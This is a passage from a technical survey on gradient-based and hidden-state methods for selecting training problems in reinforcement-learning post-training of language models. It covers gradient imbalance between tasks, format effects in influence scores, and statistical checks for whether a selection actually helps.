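LearnAlign's target is the weighted average gradient of the pool, so a large majority can dominate it, as algebra dominated the mixed validation set in the earlier example. Suppose 88% of the problems have the gradient a and the other 12%, the puzzles, have a perpendicular gradient b of the same length. With equal weights, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with a and 0.14 with b. Every majority problem would rank above every puzzle, so the top 5% would contain no puzzles.

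Two papers give some support to the assumption that the gradients of different domains are nearly perpendicular. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that supervised gradients from different tasks share a large component. In GRPO, however, the advantages for each problem sum to zero, so any component that all rollouts share cancels out. Under the paper's assumptions, only a small overlap between tasks remains. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) measured how reinforcement learning in separate domains changed a model's parameters. The cosines between the changes were positive but modest, and the changes from the three reasoning domains were more alike than the rest.

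*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found more conflict between domains. The gradients for mathematics and code had negative cosines with those for almost every other domain, and the most negative cosine was between mathematics and code. The paper suggests this is because base models, Qwen3 in particular, have already learned so much of both.

Even a small overlap between a and b can substantially change a minority's cosine with the average. In the example above, a cosine of 0.1 between a and b would raise the puzzles' cosine with the average from 0.14 to 0.23. A cosine of −0.2 would lower it to −0.06, so the puzzles would rank below problems that produce no gradient.

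LearnAlign's actual selection was very different from this prediction, since 47.2% of it consisted of puzzles at step 0. A possible explanation is that the puzzles' gradients resembled each other much more than the other gradients did. Li and colleagues score each problem by its average agreement with the whole pool. Let c_M be the average cosine between two majority problems and c_P the average cosine between two puzzles. If the domains are perpendicular and the pass-rate weights are equal, the average scores are

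$$\text{majority: } 0.88\,c_M \qquad\qquad \text{puzzles: } 0.12\,c_P$$

The puzzles score higher on average when c_P is more than 7.3 times c_M. With c_P = 0.30 and c_M = 0.03, for example, the puzzles average 0.036 and the majority 0.026. A ratio this large is plausible because Countdown puzzles are all of one kind, while WebInstruct and DAPO cover many topics. A small domain can then score higher than a larger one because its gradients are more similar to each other.

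Yang and colleagues did not measure these cosines, and LearnAlign's pass-rate weight makes the condition for this explanation harder to meet. The policy solved few puzzles at first, so their weights were probably low. A puzzle's weight affects both its own score and its contribution to the average, so if the puzzles had half the weight of the other problems, c_P would have to be about 29 times c_M. But LearnAlign keeps only the top 5%, and its selection at step 0 corresponds to about a fifth of the puzzles, so it could select many puzzles even if their average score was lower.

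The weight could also explain why LearnAlign's share of puzzles rose during training. As the pass rate on a puzzle rises from 10% to 28%, its weight grows from 0.09 to 0.20. Training on puzzles therefore makes LearnAlign more likely to select puzzles in the next round.

LearnAlign did not use information about the target task. It would have made the same initial selection, nearly half of it puzzles, if Yang and colleagues had wanted to improve the model at competition mathematics. Its good result on Countdown therefore depended on the target happening to be in the domain it favored.

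### Gradient sizes that differ between tasks

Tasks also differ in the size of their gradients. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on a mix of programming, Countdown, MATH and FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. They drew problems from each task equally often so that dataset size would not affect the results. For the 7B model, the squared length of the average gradient was up to 15 times as large for programming as for MATH. In a second mix, with three mathematics datasets, it was up to 33 times as large for simple arithmetic as for the others.

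Sampling noise makes estimated gradients longer, so to measure these lengths, Wu and colleagues split each batch in half and took the inner product of the two halves' average gradients. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels out on average. To save computation, they used only the gradient of the model's last attention block.

Larger gradients did not mean faster learning. The 7B model's training reward rose least on programming, the task with the largest gradients. On arithmetic, most of the gains came early in training, but its gradients remained the largest.

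Wu and colleagues then tested whether training more on tasks with larger gradients helps. They drew such tasks more often but gave every task at least a 10% chance. The table gives average test accuracy with equal sampling and with gradient-based sampling.

| Model | Four different tasks | Three mathematics tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% → 50.5% | 63.3% → 64.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6% → 46.1% | 55.6% → 55.2% |
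| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% → 60.5% | 69.7% → 66.0% |

The average fell in five of six cases, sometimes by less than a point. Wu and colleagues conclude only that gradient size is an unreliable guide to learning gains across tasks, not that large gradients are bad. Within a single task, larger gradients tended to come with larger gains.

A simple loss function shows how this can happen. If a task's loss is ½ax², where a is the curvature and x is the distance from the best parameter value, the squared gradient is a²x², which is 2a times the remaining loss. Within one task a is fixed, so a larger gradient means more left to learn. But two tasks with the same remaining loss and curvatures of 1 and 15 have squared gradients that differ by a factor of 15.

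Wu and colleagues tested simpler explanations for the imbalance, but differences in reward, answer length and prompt length did not account for it. Within a task, the size of the gradients rose with the size of the advantages, but advantages of the same size went with very different gradients on different tasks.

These measurements are also relevant to the explanation for LearnAlign's puzzles. The squared length of a task's average gradient equals the average inner product between two gradients drawn at random from that task. The factors of 15 and 33 therefore show that these inner products can differ enough between tasks to outweigh one task's large majority in the data. However, the inner products depend on both the gradients' lengths and how well their directions agree, and LearnAlign removes the effect of length. Countdown scores also fell by 2.0 to 7.5 points when Wu and colleagues favoured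 large gradients, which suggests that Countdown's average gradient was not among the largest.

GradAlign's cosine removes differences in gradient length between candidates, but not between validation problems. Suppose half of a validation set is programming and half is MATH, their average gradients are perpendicular, and the squared length of the programming gradient is 15 times that of the MATH gradient. The target direction then has a cosine of 0.97 with programming and 0.25 with MATH, so it favors programming even though the validation set is balanced. Scaling each task's average gradient to length 1 before combining them would correct this, as would CROPI's separate rankings.

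A balanced selection can still produce unbalanced updates, because training uses the original gradients. In the same example, programming gradients are about 3.9 times as long as MATH gradients, so the selection would need almost four MATH problems per programming problem for both to influence the update's direction equally. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on four domains at once learned less in mathematics, chat and instruction following than models trained on each domain separately. The gap was smaller for code.

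Other methods correct the imbalance during training. *GoLongRL* (2026) adjusts the advantages so that tasks with different kinds of rewards produce gradients of similar size, while keeping differences in difficulty within each task. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) gives more weight to tasks on which the policy performs poorly and improves slowly, because weighting by low reward alone can leave some tasks behind. It measures improvement as the change in a task's objective from one update to the next, so a large gradient alone does not count as improvement.

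### When most problems are too easy

GradAlign has no pass-rate term, but it still tends to rank very easy problems lower. If all 16 rollouts are correct, the score is zero. If one is wrong, the gradient has about as much sampling noise as with eight wrong, because the squared advantages add up to 16 in both cases, but the useful part of the gradient is smaller. By the earlier formula, the useful part is proportional to √(n(16 − n))/16, where n is the number of correct rollouts. This value is 0.50 for eight correct rollouts and 0.24 for fifteen.

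A problem with a 95% pass rate has about a third as much signal as one with a 50% pass rate, averaged over all groups, including those in which every rollout is correct. This assumes that correct and wrong rollouts differ by the same amount on both problems. When noise dominates the gradient, the expected cosine between a problem's gradient and the target shrinks by about the same factor. An easy problem can still rank high if its gradient agrees unusually well with the target.

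Yang and colleagues used WebInstruct to test this second condition, with the following test results after 100 updates.

| Test | GradAlign | Random | Pass rate | LearnAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 35.7% | 35.5% | 31.6% | 32.7% |
| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | 59.3% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 57.9% |
| 2023 AMC | 64.2% | 60.0% | 62.3% | 61.5% |
| 2024–25 AIME | 18.3% | 17.2% | 17.8% | 16.1% |
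| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 57.9% | 57.1% | 55.1% | 56.6% |
| Average | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 45.0% |

GradAlign has the highest score on every test, but TheoremQA and the 2023 AMC account for about 80% of its total lead over random selection. Its leads on the other three tests are between 0.2 and 1.1 points. On the 60 AIME problems, 1.1 points corresponds to less than one problem.

The experiments also provide less evidence about easy problems than their purpose suggests. In the first four tests, which used Qwen3-8B-Base, the preliminary filter kept only problems with pass rates between 20% and 80%. This removed most problems that were too easy at the start, although others may have become too easy later. Only the MMLU-Pro experiment, with a 1.5B model, used the unfiltered corpus, and GradAlign led by 0.8 points there.

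They don't report how difficult the selected problems were, either. In the Countdown and coin-toss experiments, the make-up of the chosen data shows what GradAlign selected for. Here its lead could come from avoiding easy problems or finding relevant ones. It could also come from avoiding wrongly graded ones, since nobody had verified the answers in this version of WebInstruct.

The SuperGPQA and TheoremQA results come from one model, trained with a single validation set that combined both tasks. GradAlign beat random selection by 4.1 points on the TheoremQA test but by 0.2 on SuperGPQA. TheoremQA's gradients could have been larger and dominated the target, as in the example with programming and MATH. On the validation set, however, GradAlign's lead was larger on SuperGPQA (3.9 points) than on TheoremQA (2.2). The difference between the two test results may therefore be chance, and only measuring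 each task's gradients separately could settle the question.

These results don't show how quickly a validation set becomes less useful as the test becomes less similar to it. GradAlign's lead was smaller on the AIME than on the 2023 AMC, which may be because the validation set was the 2022 AMC. But if a closer match always gave a larger gain, the lead should have been largest on the 2022 AMC itself, where it was only 1.2 points, far less than on the 2023 AMC.

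Removing all easy problems could also slow training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that easy subsets tend to have larger gradients than hard ones, and argues that updates on a mixed set therefore favour progress on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. But in its experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned much more slowly from hard problems alone than from the full dataset. A selection method has to limit the influence of easy problems without discarding the ones the policy can still learn from.

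### When the selection becomes too narrow

Selecting for a target makes the training data more uniform. In CROPI's ranking for GSM8K, 99 of the top 100 problems eventually came from GSM8K. Selecting by source label would have produced nearly the same list, as with Countdown.

CROPI's training data was broader than the top 100, though. Each phase used about 4,700 problems and combined the ranking for GSM8K with one for MATH. The selected MATH problems also became harder as training went on, based on their human-assigned difficulty levels. The data can therefore narrow in subject while still changing in difficulty.

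Zhu and colleagues also observed lower entropy when training on selected data than on the whole pool. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, so lower entropy means less varied answers. They warn that this could limit exploration later in training. Several of the selection methods lowered entropy, so the effect is not specific to influence scores.

The benchmarks that CROPI did not target show no general decline relative to training on the whole pool.

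| Model | Updates | Whole pool | CROPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 500 | 27.0% | 26.4% |
| 1.5B | 1,000 | 27.1% | 29.6% |
| 7B | 300 | 57.9% | 62.1% |
| 7B | 600 | 56.7% | 59.7% |
| 1.5B, long reasoning | 150 | 75.5% | 76.8% |
| 1.5B, long reasoning | 300 | 78.1% | 77.9% |

CROPI scored higher in four of the six comparisons. But between 300 and 600 updates, the 7B model's accuracy on its two untargeted benchmarks fell by 2.4 points with CROPI and 1.2 points with the whole pool, while its accuracy on the targeted benchmarks rose in both runs. This could be an early sign of narrowing, but it could also be noise, because one of the untargeted benchmarks, the 2023 AMC, is small.

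A developer who wants to preserve other abilities could fill part of each batch with randomly chosen problems. If a fifth of GradAlign's initial Countdown selection had been random, puzzles would have made up about 77% of it instead of 92.9%, still more than six times their share of the pool.

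## Checking whether the selection worked

Accuracy can rise after training on selected problems even if the gradient scores did not identify useful ones. The scores may reflect something simpler, such as the form of the answers, and chance or a method that needs less compute could have produced the same gain. Two controlled studies from 2026 examined what affects gradient similarity, but both used supervised training, so their findings apply to policy gradients only under certain conditions.

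### Task or answer format

Xia and colleagues argued that LESS finds examples that require the same reasoning skills as the target, not just examples that look similar. Ordinary benchmarks can't settle this, because tests of similar abilities often share an answer format. So in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same questions in several formats.

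The researchers took five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reading, school mathematics, science and the output of short programs. They put each benchmark into seven answer formats in three classes: two kinds of yes-or-no answer, four ways of labelling four options, and JSON, a structured data format. Any two of the resulting 35 datasets can share a task, a format class, both or neither. For each of 64 examples per dataset, the researchers computed the gradient of the loss on the answer tokens. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosines between the gradients for all pairs of examples from the two datasets.

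Noise in the gradients lowers this average, so they corrected for it. If ĉ(A, B) is the average cosine between datasets A and B, and c_A and c_B are the average cosines within each, the corrected alignment is

$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}$$

For example, if the average cosine is 0.1 between examples from the same dataset and 0.04 between examples from different datasets, the corrected alignment is 0.4.

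That is roughly what they found for different tasks in the same format class. When the same task appeared in two different format classes, the alignment was about zero, no higher than for datasets that shared neither task nor format class. Format mattered more than task in all eight models, which had 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at every stage of training from early pre-training onwards.

Kim and colleagues also examined the examples that LESS selected for three benchmarks. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool, but they still made up only about 3% of the selection because they were only 0.9% of the pool. The share of long answers changed more, falling from 68% in the pool to about 14% in the selection. For BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, written-out reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the selection as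 in the pool, and for TydiQA, a reading test, short answers were 1.9 times as common.

These results contradict the usual explanation of why LESS works, but not its measured gains. Kim and colleagues point out that training on the target's format often raises benchmark scores. Problems arise when a pool contains many examples that match the target's format but not its task.

### Whether the scores find the examples that mattered

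In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if one training example were missing. To first establish which examples a model had learned from, they trained one small language model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern. If only the first model learned the pattern, the removed sentences must have taught it, and a good influence function should give them high scores. They repeated the test for facts by removing sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland.

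The largest models were trained on 5.6 billion tokens. For each test sentence, the researchers ranked about 5 million training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern. To isolate the pattern, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on a nearly identical wrong sentence, such as "The boy hurt herself" for "The boy hurt himself".

They compared three versions of the score. GradSim takes the cosine between plain gradients, which makes it the closest to GradAlign's score, while TrackStar and K-FAC also adjust for the curvature of the loss. With the best version, examples of the removed pattern filled up to 86% of the top-ten positions for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. GradSim was consistently the weakest. BM25, a standard search formula that counts matching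 words, found the reflexive sentences every time but did worse than the best gradient method on two of the other three patterns and on facts.

A sentence without the pattern can still be relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" helps a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself", and most of the other top-ranked sentences had a similar connection. The results for facts are less reassuring. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for K-FAC mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

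Some of these sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as a place and a date. Overall, such fragments made up 22% of the top-ranked sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives a single name great weight in a very short text. GradAlign's cosine similarity uses the same scaling, so it could also favour short rollouts, because they contain little that would turn the gradient away from the target. A developer can check for this by comparing the lengths of rollouts on selected and rejected problems.

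The study used one training run per setting, and its evidence is weaker for facts than for grammar. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on the facts by only 3 to 4 points, so the models had evidently learned many of them from other text.

### What would carry over to policy gradients

The gradients in the format study came only from the answer, which was often a single word or letter. A policy gradient also covers the reasoning. As noted earlier, a format shared by all rollouts on a problem cancels out. Format can therefore affect the score only if rollouts differ in format and the difference affects their rewards.

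Suppose a rollout earns a reward of 1 only if its reasoning is correct and its answer has the required format. Correct reasoning and correct format each add a component to the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, and the two components are perpendicular and equally long. Each component's weight in the expected policy gradient is proportional to the covariance between the reward and getting that part right. If the policy gets each part right half the time, independently of the other, both covariances are 0.125 and the components have equal weight. If the policy instead gets the format right 98% of the time and the reasoning still half the time, the covariances are 0.0098 for format and 0.245 for reasoning, so the format component has only 4% of the reasoning component's weight.

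Format is therefore most likely to dominate at the start of training, especially in a base model that hasn't learned how to present its answers. GradAlign's Countdown results fit this pattern. The puzzles ask for an arithmetic expression, whereas most mathematics problems ask for a value, and the share of puzzles in the selection fell from 93% to 62% during training. But no experiment has separated the effect of format from that of subject in these results. A developer could separate them by writing a few hundred candidate problems in two formats, such as numerical answer and multiple choice, and scoring both versions. If the scores depend more on the format than on the problem, the method is selecting for format.

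The influence study suggests a benefit of GRPO. For reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore", the researchers could find the relevant training data only by subtracting a training sentence's influence on the wrong test sentence from its influence on the correct one. GRPO makes a similar subtraction, because wrong rollouts have negative advantages. However, the test sentences in each pair differed by only a word or two, while a correct and a wrong rollout can differ throughout, so GRPO's contrast will be this precise only if the two rollouts are otherwise alike.

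Neither study trained a model on data it had selected by gradient similarity. A score can improve training even if it doesn't pick out the examples a person would expect, so the final test has to be how well the trained model performs compared with models trained using methods that need less compute.

### Scores that need no gradients

Some selection methods use hidden states, the vectors a language model computes for each token at each layer, instead of gradients. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduced SHIFT, which generates one rollout per problem and measures how far the hidden state moves between the first and last tokens of the reasoning. SHIFT prioritizes problems that have large movements and differ from those already selected. It doesn't use reference answers during selection, so people only have to write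 answers for the selected problems.

The researchers trained a 1.5B model on seven problems from MATH-500 and tested it on 150 others. It reached 62.7% when SHIFT chose the seven problems, compared with an average of 53.7% for five random selections and 66.0% for training on all 350 available problems. Two methods that used text embeddings to pick a varied set did worse than random selection, at 44.7% and 47.3%. With 14 training problems, the first method rose to 56.0%, slightly above random selection, while the second fell to 45.3%.

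They also tested the score directly by training on one problem at a time. The five problems with the highest scores raised accuracy by 14.7 points on average, and the five with the lowest by 8.5. This supports the ranking, but the test covered only ten problems, all from the two extremes. Even the least useful problem raised accuracy by 2.3 points, so that much of the gain did not depend on the choice of problem. The same experiment would be a good test of an alignment score.

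*Angles Don't Lie* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) introduced GAIN-RL, which prefers problems whose tokens have hidden states pointing in similar directions. The researchers connect this similarity to the size of the gradient. They report training more than 2.5 times as fast as ordinary GRPO, and better results with half the data than with all of it. *UFO-RL* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) selects problems by the model's uncertainty and reports matching or beating full-data training with 10% of them. These headline results use the whole pool as the baseline, so they don't show how much of the gain a random half or tenth would have produced.

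Other methods predict pass rates from past rewards. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RLVR Training via Weighted Mutual Information Data Selection*, developed INSIGHT, which keeps a probability distribution over each problem's pass rate and updates it whenever the problem appears in training. If the distribution has mean m and rests on n observations, including two imaginary ones at the start, one more rollout is expected to reduce its variance by

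$$\frac{m(1-m)}{(n+1)^2}$$

For a problem with a mean of 50%, this is 0.028 before any rollouts and 0.002 after eight. A filter based only on how close pass rates are to 50% would treat both cases the same. INSIGHT multiplies a measure of expected information by a weight for difficulty, which favours pass rates somewhat below 50%. It needs no rollouts beyond those used in training.

Knowing a pass rate more precisely does not in itself improve the policy. When Zhou and colleagues selected only the problems with the fewest observations, they got about the same results as with random selection. The complete method beat random selection by an average of 1.1 to 1.4 points on three models. Much of that gain came from Countdown, where the method scored 2.7 to 5.1 points higher. On the five mathematics tests, it scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on average.

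The table compares these methods and the gradient-based ones with random selection, using the average accuracy from each paper.

| Method | Setting | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one test, 7 problems | 53.7% | 62.7% |
| SHIFT | Llama-3-8B, one test, 7 problems | 23.4% | 25.2% |
| INSIGHT | Qwen3-0.6B, six tests | 42.2% | 43.6% |
| INSIGHT | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, six tests | 63.9% | 65.0% |
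| LearnAlign | Qwen2.5-3B, five tests | 34.8% | 42.4% |
| CROPI (Zhu and colleagues) | 1.5B model, two tests | 68.0% | 70.3% |
| GradAlign | WebInstruct, five tests | 45.0% | 47.1% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, pools, amounts of data and tests all differ. SHIFT's gain, for example, is 9.0 points on one model and 1.8 on another. The SHIFT and INSIGHT papers don't compare against any gradient-based method, and the experiments with GradAlign and CROPI don't include SHIFT or INSIGHT. The closest thing to a direct comparison is LearnAlign's ablation, where replacing gradients with hidden features lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. *IRDS* (2026) combines hidden-state features with gradients, so a developer may not have to choose between them.

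### Checks before training

To find out whether gradient-based selection works on a particular pool, a developer can start with two checks that need no training runs. If either fails, there is little reason to run the later checks.

The first check is to score the same problems twice, with new rollouts each time for both the candidates and the validation set. If the two scorings shared a target direction, any error in it would raise their agreement. The comparison should exclude problems that score exactly zero both times, since those scores agree only because the policy always or never solves the problem. A correlation measured on n problems has a standard error of about 1/√n when the true value is near zero. With 200 problems the standard error is 0.07, which is too large to detect the correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 estimated earlier for GradAlign with 16 rollouts, but with 1,000 problems it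 falls to 0.03.

If the correlation is indistinguishable from zero, the selection is close to random and needs more rollouts or a better target. A high correlation shows only that the score is repeatable, which would also be true of a score that responded to answer length or format. Repeating the check later in training is worthwhile because the policy will have made the easiest improvements by then, and the problems may have less in common.

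The second check is to plant corrupted problems and count how many the method selects. Suppose a developer corrupts the rewards on 256 of 5,120 candidates and the method keeps the top quarter. If the scores did not separate corrupted problems from clean ones, the method would keep about 64 of the corrupted problems, give or take 14. If the two groups' scores were as far apart as at the start of GradAlign's coin-toss experiment, it would keep only about 10. The developer does not have to train on the planted problems.

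Random coin-toss rewards are the easiest corruption to detect, so the test should also include wrong reference answers taken from the policy's own frequent mistakes. If a language model grades the answers, some candidates should reward a style that this judge is known to favour. A count near 64 means the score does not detect the error. A count well above 64 is worse, because it suggests the target direction contains the same error.

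### Checks on the trained model

The next check compares the selected problems with a random selection of the same size. The random problems should come from those the policy solves sometimes but not always. Otherwise, the method gets credit for gains that a simple pass-rate filter would produce. The random problems should also be redrawn as often as the method updates its selection. CROPI's random control drew from the whole pool, so it met only the second condition. If the method's lead disappears against a control that meets both, the gradients added nothing beyond the filter.

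In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods of selecting or reweighting rollouts with uniform sampling, using 12 training runs each on Qwen2.5-7B-base. None of the eight used gradient alignment. GRPO with uniform sampling raised average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 7.8 points. The best method, a filter for pass rates between 20% and 80%, added another 0.08 points, and none of the eight differed from uniform sampling by more than chance could explain. Liang and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the methods equivalent or rule out gains with longer training.

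Their results also show why the control must come from the same series of runs. A separate series compared methods that adjust the mix of mathematics, logic and science with a fixed mix of one third each. Uniform sampling in the first series used the same mix but averaged 49.8%, while the fixed mix in the second averaged 49.0%. This 0.8-point difference is larger than the best gain over the fixed mix, which was 0.6 points. If the second series had used the control from the first, its three small gains would have appeared as small losses.

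GradAlign and the random control should also get the same total computation. *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) notes that some selection methods, including gradient alignment, first train on the original data or a warm-up set for several epochs. That training, the rollouts for scoring and the gradient computations all count towards the total. The random control should get the extra updates that this computation would allow, about 52 for every 100 in GradAlign's standard setting. The check fails if GradAlign is ahead after equal numbers of updates but not after equal computation.

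Comparing gradient selection with selection by source label or text embedding shows whether the gradients contain information that the text doesn't. If nearly all the selected problems come from one source, the developer can train on a random sample from that source. If there are no labels, an embedding model can rank the pool by similarity to the validation problems. Equal accuracy would mean that the gradients had only found the right subject, using more computation. The embedding methods tested against SHIFT selected for variety rather than similarity to a target, so those tests don't show whether similarity ranking would work as well as gradients. A third control could select problems by answer format alone.

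Results from instruction tuning are a strong reason to include these controls. According to Kim and colleagues, *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2025) found that LESS does not beat random selection when the pool is large. They also cite work in which word matching remained competitive with gradients for tracing facts to their sources. The instruction-tuning result doesn't carry over directly, because GradAlign rescores problems as the policy changes and GRPO's gradients depend on rewards. But it shows that a method's advantage on one pool can disappear on a larger one.

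The selected data also has to help on tasks outside the validation set. These tasks are best chosen before training, with at least one from a different domain. Liang and colleagues ranked nine training methods for the same model twice, once on six benchmarks with no logic tasks and once on all 12. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, so the method that appeared best depended on the choice of benchmarks. One method had the highest average in logic and the lowest in science. Gradient-based selection would typically fail by improving results on tests that resemble the validation set and worsening them elsewhere.

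A sudden drop in scores can also come from the evaluation. In an earlier version of the DataFlex-RL experiments with Llama, the grading program silently gave zero on mathematics benchmarks it did not support. Grading a few answers from every benchmark by hand before the first training run can prevent this.

### Test size and repeated runs

Small benchmarks make it hard to tell whether a method passed any of these checks. If a model has an accuracy of p on n independent problems, with one attempt each, the standard error is

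$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 40 problems and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is √(0.24/40) = 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is therefore about 45% to 75%. Each problem is worth 2.5 points, so a lead of 4 or 5 points is about two problems.

Two models are usually tested on the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise because only problems that exactly one model solves affect the difference. Suppose one model solves 26 of 40 problems and the other solves 24, with four solved only by the first and two only by the second. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.1. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least as uneven as four to two would occur 69% of the time.

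Averaging over several attempts per problem reduces the standard error less than one might expect. Suppose a test has 40 problems and a total variance of 0.24, with 0.10 from chance within each problem and 0.14 from differences in difficulty between problems. Using 16 attempts per problem lowers the standard error from 7.7 to 6.0 points, and even unlimited attempts would lower it only to 5.9. The remaining error comes from using only 40 problems to represent all problems of that kind. Adding problems reduces both sources of error. If two models get different results on 15% of problems, a test needs about 660 problems for a 3-point difference to equal two standard errors.

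On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, a 4B model scored 2.3 points higher with INSIGHT than with random selection, or 0.7 of a problem. With 16 attempts per problem and the same variance within problems as above, sampling the answers would alone give the difference a standard error of about 2 points. The lead on this test is therefore weak evidence, although a consistent pattern across many tests would be stronger.

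These calculations all leave out the variation between training runs, which a larger test can't remove. Two runs of the same method can produce different models because the order of the problems and the sampled rollouts differ. The last check is therefore to repeat the whole procedure, including selection, with several random seeds. Each run on the selected data should be paired with a run that uses the same seed and randomly selected data, so that the developer can analyse the differences within pairs.

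The DataFlex-RL results give an idea of how many pairs this takes. With 12 pairs, the 95% interval for the pass-rate filter's difference from uniform sampling was −0.67 to +0.82 points, which implies that the per-pair differences had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With three pairs, the interval would be about ±2.9 points, wide enough to hide most of the gains in the table above. The method that led after the first three seeds was 0.4 points below uniform sampling after all 12.

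A confidence interval can't be computed from a single pair of runs. If the variation is similar in other experiments, a 2-point lead in one pair could be due to chance, even when the score is averaged over 12 benchmarks. Narrowing the interval to ±0.9 points would take about nine pairs, and a method that rescores its candidates with fresh rollouts has to repeat the scoring for each pair.
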